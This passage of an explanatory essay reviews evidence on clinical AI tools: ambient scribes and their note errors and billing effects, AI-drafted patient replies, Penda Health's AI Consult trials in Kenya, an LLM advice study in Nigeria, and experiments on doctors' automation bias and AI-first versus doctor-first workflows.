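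UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* announced a saving of 30 minutes a day in documentation, but the trial's half-hour estimate was for work outside working hours. That estimate fell to 0.19 hours (about 11 minutes) and lost statistical significance when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of daily observations.

Larger and more direct observational studies found savings of a similar size. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, of whom 1,809 adopted an AI scribe. Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, had observers time nine clinicians in Singapore through 169 consultations.

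| Study | Design | Time saved on notes |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | Randomised | 23 seconds a note |
| UCLA, DAX | Randomised | No significant saving |
| Wisconsin, Abridge | Randomised | 22 minutes a day |
| Five US centres | Adopters compared with others over time | 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours |
| Singapore, in-house tool | Matched sessions with and without the scribe | 48 seconds a consultation |

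Doctors tend to think AI scribes save them more time than computer records show. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes according to those records, while most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic.

### Burnout improved more than time did

In Wisconsin, the burnout score fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, about a fifth of its starting level, and the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. At UCLA, doctors with either scribe scored about 7% better on a burnout questionnaire than those without one. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in which doctors tried two products in turn, found that both reduced burnout, although doctors saved more time with one and were more satisfied with it.

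DAX users at UCLA reported less burnout without saving significant time, so time savings cannot fully explain the improvement. Remembering a conversation while typing is tiring, and a scribe may spare doctors that effort even if they finish no earlier. In Singapore, clinicians' eye contact with patients rose from 69.6% to 77.1% of the consultation, while total time per patient hardly changed. But doctors in these trials knew whether they had a scribe, and people given a tool they wanted may rate their work more favorably for a while.

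The pooled evidence is less certain than the individual trials suggest. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports a range of effects on documentation time from a large saving to a substantial increase. Its burnout results are also uncertain enough that the next hospital to install an AI scribe might see no benefit.

### More billing and a few more visits

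Rotenstein and colleagues found that adopters of AI scribes saw 0.49 more patients a week, according to HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026). A doctor with 32 scheduled hours a week would save about an hour a week on notes and see one extra patient every two weeks, so hospitals had apparently not filled most of the saved time with appointments. Doctors did not clearly get that time back in the evening either, since ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) reports no significant change in after-hours EHR time. Some of it may have gone to longer conversations or other desk work.

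A study of AI scribes at UCSF measured the work of 1,565 doctors in relative value units, which Medicare uses to set payment. *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that scribe users billed 5.8% more units a week but had 2.8% more patient encounters, so about half of the increase came from billing more for each encounter. The full increase was worth $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare's rates, and insurers did not reject more claims.

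A scribe can raise the bill because a fuller note can justify a higher-paid level of visit. Advisory Board (2026) adds that scribes often suggest billing codes that a doctor would not have included. It also quotes Caroline Pearson, director of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, as saying that investors, insurers and providers had told her privately that scribes were clearly increasing "coding intensity".

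The public evidence is weaker than those private remarks. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* describes an analysis by the data company Trilliant Health, which covered six health systems that had announced they were using scribes. Visits shifted towards the two highest-paid levels between 2018 and 2024, but the 2021 change in billing rules could have moved visits up a level without any AI. At UCSF, the scribe users were voluntary early adopters, and the researchers could not tell whether the users had provided more care or recorded it more completely.

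Trilliant's chief research officer said in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that higher codes may reflect more accurate notes, not deliberate overbilling. That is plausible, and doctors deserve payment for work they have done. But someone still has to pay the difference, and Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* points to higher premiums and to larger bills for people without insurance or with high deductibles. Order entry had a similar effect when it helped hospitals bill for previously unpaid work.

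Hospitals can also save on staff. Wisconsin cut the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe from 250 to 35, which reduced costs by $4.4 million. The hospital keeps this saving, which is easier to verify than any time saved for doctors.

### "Continue tacrolimus"

Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, described a serious error by an AI scribe at a National Academies workshop in April 2026. Her patient was having serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. According to Yazdany's *AI and the Clinical Note*, their decision was "Stop the drug", but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus".

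If a doctor signs such a note, a colleague who renews the prescription has no reason to doubt it. At the same workshop, Lee warned in *AI in Clinical Practice* that the next AI tool to summarise the record would treat the error as confirmed history, much as the barcode scan seemed to confirm Pablo Garcia's overdose.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes to estimate how common errors are. They had an AI model search the 565 resulting notes for possible errors, then told that model and one from another company to reject every candidate they defensibly could. They found that 31.3% of notes had at least one confirmed failure. Many involved allergies, drugs or an invented patient identity. Notes of telephone calls from two of the products included physical examinations. In one call, the clinician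 said an examination was impossible, but the note still had an examination section describing the rash.

The scribes had no access to patient records, which hospitals often provide. Excluding the invented names and dates that a record would have prevented, the rate was 24.8%. The strictness of the review affects the rate far more. When Fox and colleagues told the same model to be lenient in confirming errors, it confirmed 79% of the candidates in a sample of notes instead of 9.3%, and the share of notes with a failure could range from 28% to 97% depending on the standard. Doctors who checked small samples agreed with 32 of 33 confirmed errors, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real failures. The one-in-three figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although we can infer little from it about how many of the errors would harm anyone.

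Doctors make mistakes in notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. They also cite a blinded comparison of eleven AI scribes with eighteen human note-takers, where the human notes scored better on every measure of quality.

The trials were not designed to count errors closely. UCLA doctors said they "occasionally" saw clinically significant inaccuracies, mostly omissions and wrong pronouns, and reported one mild safety event. Wisconsin's notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, but the research team used an LLM to grade them. An LLM can fairly easily compare a sentence with the transcript, but noticing that a sentence is missing is harder. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in the human audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed.

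### Draft replies and the errors doctors sent

The first hospitals to try AI-drafted replies hoped to reduce the time doctors spent on their inboxes, which for family doctors was as much as they spent on notes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafting tools from 2023 to 2025. Doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. The drafts were usually longer than doctors' own replies, which gave doctors more to read. In one published example, the draft had 103 words and the doctor sent 59. Time savings were inconsistent across the studies.

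Many doctors still felt less burdened. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (Sucharitrak, 2026) cites an early study in which draft replies saved no time but significantly reduced workload and exhaustion. That study had no comparison group, so the relief may have had other causes. Editing an imperfect draft may also feel easier than writing from scratch.

Newer results have not settled whether the tools save time. NYU researchers found that AI cut reply time by about 7%, or 20 seconds, but TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* notes that reviewing and editing might cancel out the gain. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations found that drafts could add editing work in some cases.

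Frequent editing doesn't show that doctors catch medical errors in AI drafts, because a doctor can fix a draft's tone and miss an error in it. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether doctors catch such errors. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the simulation, in which 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area answered 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers examined the edits to see whether the doctors had removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

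According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the errors adequately, and doctors sent many faulty drafts without any edits. If that range holds for each of the four drafts, doctors sent 52 to 60 of the 80 faulty replies with the error still in them and caught only 25% to 35% of the errors, far below the 80% in the earlier example of a clinician checking 1,000 drafts.

The simulation included only twenty doctors, and they may have been less careful because no real patient was waiting for an answer. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. If errors are rarer in practice, doctors will have less reason to expect them and may catch a smaller share of them. Every message came with a draft, so the simulation did not measure how many mistakes the same doctors would have made writing their own replies.

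### What careful reading costs

A doctor who decided during a visit to stop tacrolimus will remember that decision if she writes the plan herself, because she has to choose what to write about the drug. If she instead reads "Continue tacrolimus" in an AI scribe's draft, she may miss the error, because the sentence is plausible for a patient who has been taking the drug. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no sentence to question. She has to recall the visit and compare it with the draft, which is much of the work the scribe was meant to save.

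Errors are even harder to notice when a note is well written. Another speaker at the workshop showed an AI-written note recording that a patient had no pain when lifting her leg to get on and off a bus, a canoe, a yacht, a funicular and a maglev train, among many others. Any doctor would distrust that note at a glance. But "Continue tacrolimus" looks like every other line in a competent plan, so the reader has no reason to slow down. Overlooking such an error is a form of automation bias, which researchers have also studied in diagnosis. The scribe trials did not compare how well doctors catch errors when reading and when writing, so the explanation remains an inference, but it fits what the doctors did in Biro's simulation.

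Reading notes carefully would use up nearly all the time that AI scribes save. According to Yazdany's slides, the average progress note at UCSF grew by about 5% with scribes, to 5,961 characters. That is roughly 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read. UCLA doctors using Nabla spent less time than that on the whole note, including any writing. The two hospitals differ, and some of a note is old text that doctors needn't reread, but they are unlikely to be reading every line.

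The measured time savings already account for the checking doctors did, so any extra checking would reduce them. Sixteen minutes across a day of 20 patients is 48 seconds per patient, so a doctor who spent another 48 seconds checking each note would have saved no time. With draft replies, looking up one test result in the record could use up the 20-second saving that NYU found. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that in simulated visits, a scribe cut documentation time by 69.1%, but the whole encounter was not significantly shorter once doctors had reviewed and edited the note.

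Sucharitrak calls the shift of work from writing to oversight "displacement of burden". Managers can make this trade-off worse. TechTarget reports a warning that managers who expect AI scribes to make clinicians more efficient may set aside less time for clinicians to review notes.

Doctors with limited time can check the riskiest parts of a note first. The audit by Fox and colleagues suggests starting with drugs, allergies and any examination the doctor doesn't remember doing. Yazdany doesn't use the scribe's assessment and plan at all, because writing is part of how she thinks. Her own plans explained which treatment she would try first and what she would do if symptoms returned, whereas the scribe's version listed drug changes and referrals. Writing the plan herself uses some of the time the scribe saves, but it keeps her in the habit of working out the part of the note where the difference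 between "continue" and "stop" matters most.

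## Language model advice in clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

At Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians write the notes and treatment plans, and an LLM called AI Consult checks them for mistakes. Older decision support also checked for mistakes, but AI Consult can comment on almost anything in the record, which a fixed rule can't do.

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised internship and works without a doctor in the room. One clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. AI Consult recommended checking his heart because it was beating fast. When she did, she heard an unusual sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri describes the case in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes'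 to clinicians* (2026) and says the tool's recommendations help her about half the time and are seldom wrong.

### Why clinicians skipped the first version

Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024. At first, clinicians had to click a button and choose the kind of feedback they wanted. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Clinicians often didn't ask for advice when a case looked familiar. Any tool that clinicians must choose to consult has this weakness, because a clinician who is confident but wrong sees no reason to ask. Slow internet connections and advice that didn't fit Kenya also discouraged use. The LLM sometimes recommended drugs that weren't sold there, and it misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

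Clinicians who asked for advice often did not act on it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by a panel of doctors of 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the first version of the system. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians at least partly adopted them in 67 of those visits (58%). They adopted only 22% of the recommendations that would have made a risky plan safer.

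Clinicians seem to have preferred the bad advice, but part of the gap may come from what counts as adopting advice. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases again, most involved omissions, such as the LLM endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician can adopt that kind of advice by keeping her plan, but she has to change the plan to benefit from a correction. The endorsement still matters because it can make her more confident in a mistake. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

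Penda's own staff had audited 99 answers from the first version and judged none unsafe. We would expect about eight unsafe answers at the rate the panel found.

### Green, yellow and red

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the patient's complaint, the diagnosis or the drugs, the EHR sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

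Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient and appears as an alert that interrupts the clinician, who can acknowledge it without changing her plan.

The colours were meant to prevent alert fatigue, but the thresholds between them took a lot of adjustment. Penda set these by giving the LLM written instructions and examples of each colour. Missing vital signs always justified a red alert, but early versions also raised red alerts for missing details of the patient's history. It was reasonable to ask for those details, but collecting them all would have taken more time than the clinics had, so Penda relaxed the threshold. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert could set off the next check before the clinician had finished typing, which produced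 a series of pointless pop-ups.

Timing also mattered. Penda first considered checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. The tool also slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, until engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

Even so, clinicians at first resolved few of the red alerts. Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert still in place. The rate began at 35–40%, about the same as among clinicians whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how their rates compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not.

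Coaching made clinicians pay attention, but a ranking like this also rewards them for agreeing with the software. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections red even when the note showed that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. A clinician who correctly ignored that alert would have received a worse score.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without AI Consult in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each clinic to the two groups. Independent doctors graded the written records of a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

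The study's figures imply that clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in about a third of visits and treatment errors in more than half. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* suggests that these unusually high rates, and the way the study measured diagnostic errors, may have inflated the improvement. The graders also agreed with one another only modestly, but random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference, so it can't easily explain the result. A preference among graders for fuller notes could explain it, because clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. By the end of the study, theirs averaged about 600 characters, compared with 490 for clinicians without it. If a clinician examined a child's ears but did not write it down, a grader would think the examination had not been done.

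Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients responded. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a poor guide to quality, since those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to do so than those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they wanted a prescription.

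The median visit also lasted longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The extra time would be a burden for a clinician with five patients an hour. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it, so an independent trial was important.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the results of that trial, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran at Penda's 16 clinics from April to July 2025 with funding from the Gates Foundation. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

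Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). But after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Michigan Public reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, although the AI group had slightly more failures.

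The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions if one group has more of its patients at clinics where treatment often fails. Suppose AI reduces failures by a quarter at each of two clinics.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4%) | 36 of 1,200 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 16 of 1,600 (1%) | 6 of 800 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 2,000 (1.6%) | 42 of 2,000 (2.1%) |

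Patients do better with AI at both clinics, but the AI group does worse overall because most of its patients went to Clinic A, where outcomes are worse. Adjusting for clinic corrects this by comparing patients within the same clinic.

The two groups of patients were also spread differently across Penda's clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the AI group and 8.6% of the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic saw 1.9% and 13%. This could happen because the researchers randomised clinical officers, not patients, and had only six or seven officers per clinic. The adjusted figure is probably fairer, but the researchers estimate from its confidence interval that AI Consult could have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one more.

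The trial was too small to establish whether the advice reduces failures. The researchers had planned it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians can ignore, especially when most patients in primary care get better anyway. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would have required about 40,000 patients, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

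A panel of six Kenyan family doctors also graded 2,000 notes. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high when the clinician had AI, and the result for the treatment plan was similar. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents these ratings as better decisions. But when the researchers looked at specific decisions, clinicians with AI were no better at prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, and no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

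AI Consult cost about four cents a patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, unlike in the earlier study. The researchers did not link any of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

The family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Doctors reject a much larger share of drug interaction warnings.

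The panel judged that only 28.4% of the officers' decisions to follow or not follow the advice were justified. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, so in at least 521 of the 716 unjustified decisions they ignored it or followed only part of it. Blind obedience therefore cannot be the main reason for the unjustified decisions.

The panel may have judged the officers too harshly, because it read the record but did not see the patient. An officer who follows the two most useful parts of a recommendation and skips a third may have a good reason she did not record, such as a patient who cannot pay for another test. Still, when more than nine in ten pieces of advice are sound and fewer than three in ten responses are, clinician review seems to be blocking more good advice than bad. Showing officers which part of the advice matters most might help them more than reminding them again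 to be careful.

### Two plans for each patient in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM advice in 660 patient visits at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The study used doctors who had examined the patients themselves. The 21 health workers who took part had three-year diplomas and would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor.

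A health worker first questioned the patient and wrote a plan without help. The LLM commented on it, and she wrote a second version. A doctor at the clinic then saw the patient separately, made a new plan and treated the patient. Patients with relevant symptoms could also have tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The doctor then graded the health worker's two plans without being told which one the LLM had influenced.

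Each patient had both plans, so an uneven spread of patients between clinics could not distort the comparison as it did in Kenya. But under this design the LLM never affected anyone's care, so the study could not measure whether patients recovered faster.

After seeing the LLM's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said that the LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the doctors found errors in 64% of the first plans and in almost as many of the second. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, while the number of tests that the doctors thought useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

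Laboratory tests found anaemia in 49 patients. Health workers had ordered an anaemia test for four of them before seeing the LLM's advice and for five afterwards, even though the advice led them to add 27 anaemia tests. The advice reduced unnecessary malaria testing, but it went wrong in one case. The LLM's advice was to make sure that the malaria test was positive before treating the patient, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug for a patient who did have malaria.

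The LLM made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, despite instructions to be brief. Abaluck and colleagues used another LLM, GPT-5, to judge whether each would bring the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's. About 53% would have done so, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. Health workers followed a third of the recommendations. The table, calculated from the study's averages, shows how well they chose which ones to follow.

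| Type of recommendation | Followed if closer to the doctor's plan | Followed if further away |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 34% |
| Drugs | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |

Overall, the health workers were barely more likely to follow a helpful recommendation than an unhelpful one. They were better at telling the two apart for patient advice, such as when to return, than for laboratory tests, perhaps because they could judge such advice from ordinary experience. Some of the "unhelpful" recommendations may have been right, since the doctor's plan is an imperfect standard. But if the health workers had been good at filtering advice, we would expect a larger gap between how often they followed helpful and unhelpful recommendations for tests too.

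### Why readers of the notes saw more improvement

Abaluck and colleagues also asked three university doctors to review written records for 59 of the patients, chosen mainly because the clinic doctor saw serious problems or a large difference between the two plans. These reviewers rated the LLM's advice as much more helpful than the clinic doctors did. The table shows the change in percentage points when health workers had the LLM's advice.

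| | University doctors reading notes | Clinic doctors who saw the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plans that could cause short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plans that could cause long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Plans preferred as less harmful | +25.4 | −7.1 |

None of the clinic doctors' results was statistically significant. With only 59 patients, some of the gap could be chance, but the two groups clearly differed in which plan they preferred.

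High blood pressure seems to explain much of the disagreement. The researchers had told the LLM to treat it as a low priority unless the patient showed signs of a severe heart condition. In a published example, the LLM still put a reading of 163/107 first in its advice about a patient with a painful leg joint. A doctor reading the record sees untreated high blood pressure and gives credit to the plan that addresses it. The doctor in the clinic may know that the patient came about her leg, or doubt that she would keep taking blood pressure pills. The university doctors had more training and may have been right about the long-term risk, so the disagreement does not prove that the LLM's advice was useless.

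Judging care from notes also favours an LLM because the LLM and the reviewer work from the same text. Both can detect a high reading with no matching treatment, but not a symptom that the health worker never asked about. The LLM's advice can therefore make a record more complete and consistent without making it describe the patient more accurately.

The results at Penda fit this explanation, since doctors reading notes there also saw clear improvement while patients' outcomes did not clearly change. They also fit a simpler explanation, that care improved a little and the trial was too small to detect it. The Kano study casts some doubt on the second explanation, because its doctors found little improvement even in the plans. However, the Kano study used a different tool, and its health workers had far less practice with it and no coaching.

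### Larger hospitals and newer models

Hospitals with many doctors may get different results. Their staff have more training, so an LLM has fewer basic errors to correct. Experienced doctors may be better at recognising bad advice, but they may also be more confident and ignore good advice, as clinicians did with Penda's first version. Hospital patients are sicker, which would make a benefit easier to measure but a mistake more dangerous. Hospital doctors already see many other alerts. Penda could rewrite its instructions to the LLM within weeks and coach about 100 clinicians, which few large hospitals could do as easily.

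Penda used GPT-4o because it was fast, and OpenAI has since released much more capable models. A better model might make fewer irrelevant recommendations and would probably know more about local drugs. The Kano researchers tested whether poor notes explained the LLM's poor recommendations by giving it the clinic doctor's description of the symptoms instead of the health worker's. Its recommendations on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the doctor's. This suggests that the model's judgement was part of the problem. Newer models could have better judgement, but they would still depend on someone to examine the patient and record the findings.

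As models improve, clinics may also be tempted to abandon the order of work that Penda and Kano used, in which health workers form their own view before the AI responds. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor who did not take part in the trial, told Michigan Public that AI could draft the notes for health workers to edit, so that they could see more patients. That could help a great deal in a country with few doctors. But Njeri had already formed her own view of the baby with the stuffy nose when the alert led her to reconsider it. If the AI had written the first draft, she would have had to find its mistakes.

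## Experiments in which doctors check AI advice

A doctor who checks AI advice can correct its mistakes, but she can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. As the AI becomes more accurate, there are fewer mistakes for her to correct and more right answers she could wrongly change, so a doctor who improves the results of a mediocre system can worsen those of an excellent one.

### When review helps

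Suppose the AI gives a wrong answer in a share *e* of cases. The doctor corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *w* of its right ones. After her review, the error rate is:

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

The table follows 1,000 cases with a doctor who corrects half of the AI's mistakes and spoils 3% of its right answers.

| AI's error rate | AI's mistakes | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Error rate after review |
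|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 24 | 12.4% |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 27 | 7.7% |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 29 | 3.9% |

This doctor's review introduces as many errors as it corrects when the AI's error rate is w ÷ (c + w), or 5.7%. If the AI's error rate is lower than that, patients get more right answers without her review.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious. At a 2% error rate, the doctor adds about three mistakes for each one she corrects, so review is worthwhile if the mistakes she corrects are more than about three times as harmful as the ones she adds. This could easily be true if she stops a few dangerous treatments and adds some needless tests.

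The formula also assumes that *c* and *w* stay the same as the AI improves. But the doctor may check less carefully when mistakes are rare, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. She may also trust the AI more and so change fewer right answers to wrong ones.

Finally, the formula assumes that each case has a right answer. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) gives the example of bone marrow samples. Experts disagree about borderline cells in these samples often enough to change some diagnoses of myeloma, a blood cancer. In such cases, an answer counted as "spoiled" may be another reasonable judgement.

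Hospitals might respond to automation bias by telling doctors to be more sceptical of AI advice. This would probably raise both the share of the AI's mistakes that doctors correct (*c*) and the share of its right answers that they spoil (*w*). Suppose *c* rises from 50% to 70% and *w* rises from 3% to 6%. The doctor's final error rate then falls from 12.4% to 10.8% if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, but rises from 7.7% to 8.4% if the AI is wrong 10% of the time.

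### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using LLMs and evaluating their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

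Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, but the trial had no group without AI. The doctors given flawed recommendations missed out on good advice for three cases, and might have got some of those cases wrong on their own. The trial does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to make bad advice harmless. It does not show that the training was useless, since every doctor had received it.

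The results allow a rough estimate of *c* and *w*. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the doctors given planted errors were right in about 62% of the cases with those errors, so *c* was about 62%. Doctors given only error-free advice chose the wrong diagnosis 9.5% of the time, so *w* was about 10%. At these rates, review would help only if the AI were wrong more than 13% of the time.

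These estimates include doctors who never looked at the advice, and they may overstate how well doctors catch errors. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, and half of the recommendations contained errors, which gave attentive doctors good reason to become suspicious. In Biro's simulation of draft replies, where errors were less common, doctors caught at most about a third of them.

### Doctor first or AI first

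A hospital can also change the order in which the doctor and the AI consider a case. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), with 70 US doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. In one group, doctors read the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. In the other, doctors answered using ordinary references, then read the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. The AI also summarized where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and critiqued each diagnosis.

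| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did significantly better with either way of working with the AI than with ordinary references. The differences between the last three rows were not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that doctors working with the AI did better or worse than the AI alone. The 75% comes from the initial answers of the doctors who went first. Some of their improvement could have come from taking a second look, since the trial did not test the effect of a second look without AI.

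An earlier trial with the same cases found that access to an ordinary chatbot did not significantly help doctors, although the chatbot alone did very well. Everett and colleagues attribute the new result to the design of the collaboration. That is plausible, but experience with AI may also have helped, since only 8% of their doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

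In Everett's trial, doctors scored about 9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI gave its analysis first. Hospitals should be careful about copying this arrangement, because the AI in this trial was usually right and doctors who followed it usually gained. Even so, reading its analysis lowered doctors' scores on these decisions in 8% of cases, while raising them in 36%. The same deference would have badly hurt doctors' performance in Qazi's study.

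The doctors also influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues had told it to ignore the doctor's answers when making its own assessment. But in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. A doctor who goes first may therefore mistake the AI's agreement for an independent second opinion when her own answers partly shaped it. Nearly all the doctors in both groups said the AI's recommendations made them more confident.

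### Microsoft's simulated patients

The AI in Everett's trial is old by the standards of late 2026. The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is more recent. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) describes it as several AI agents working together like a panel of doctors. It starts with limited information about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. Microsoft's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), accompanied a paper in *Science* in October.

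EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 very hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on some more ordinary ones from emergency departments. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the hard cases correctly. Generalist doctors got 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On the emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

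The size of the gap depends a lot on the conditions. Letting doctors use references raised their score on the hard cases by more than half. They still had to work alone, whereas a generalist with a puzzling patient would normally call a specialist. Simulated patients also answer every question clearly, and their test results never go missing. Hard cases from a leading journal don't represent ordinary practice well, and the gap was smaller on the emergency cases, at 33 points instead of 47.

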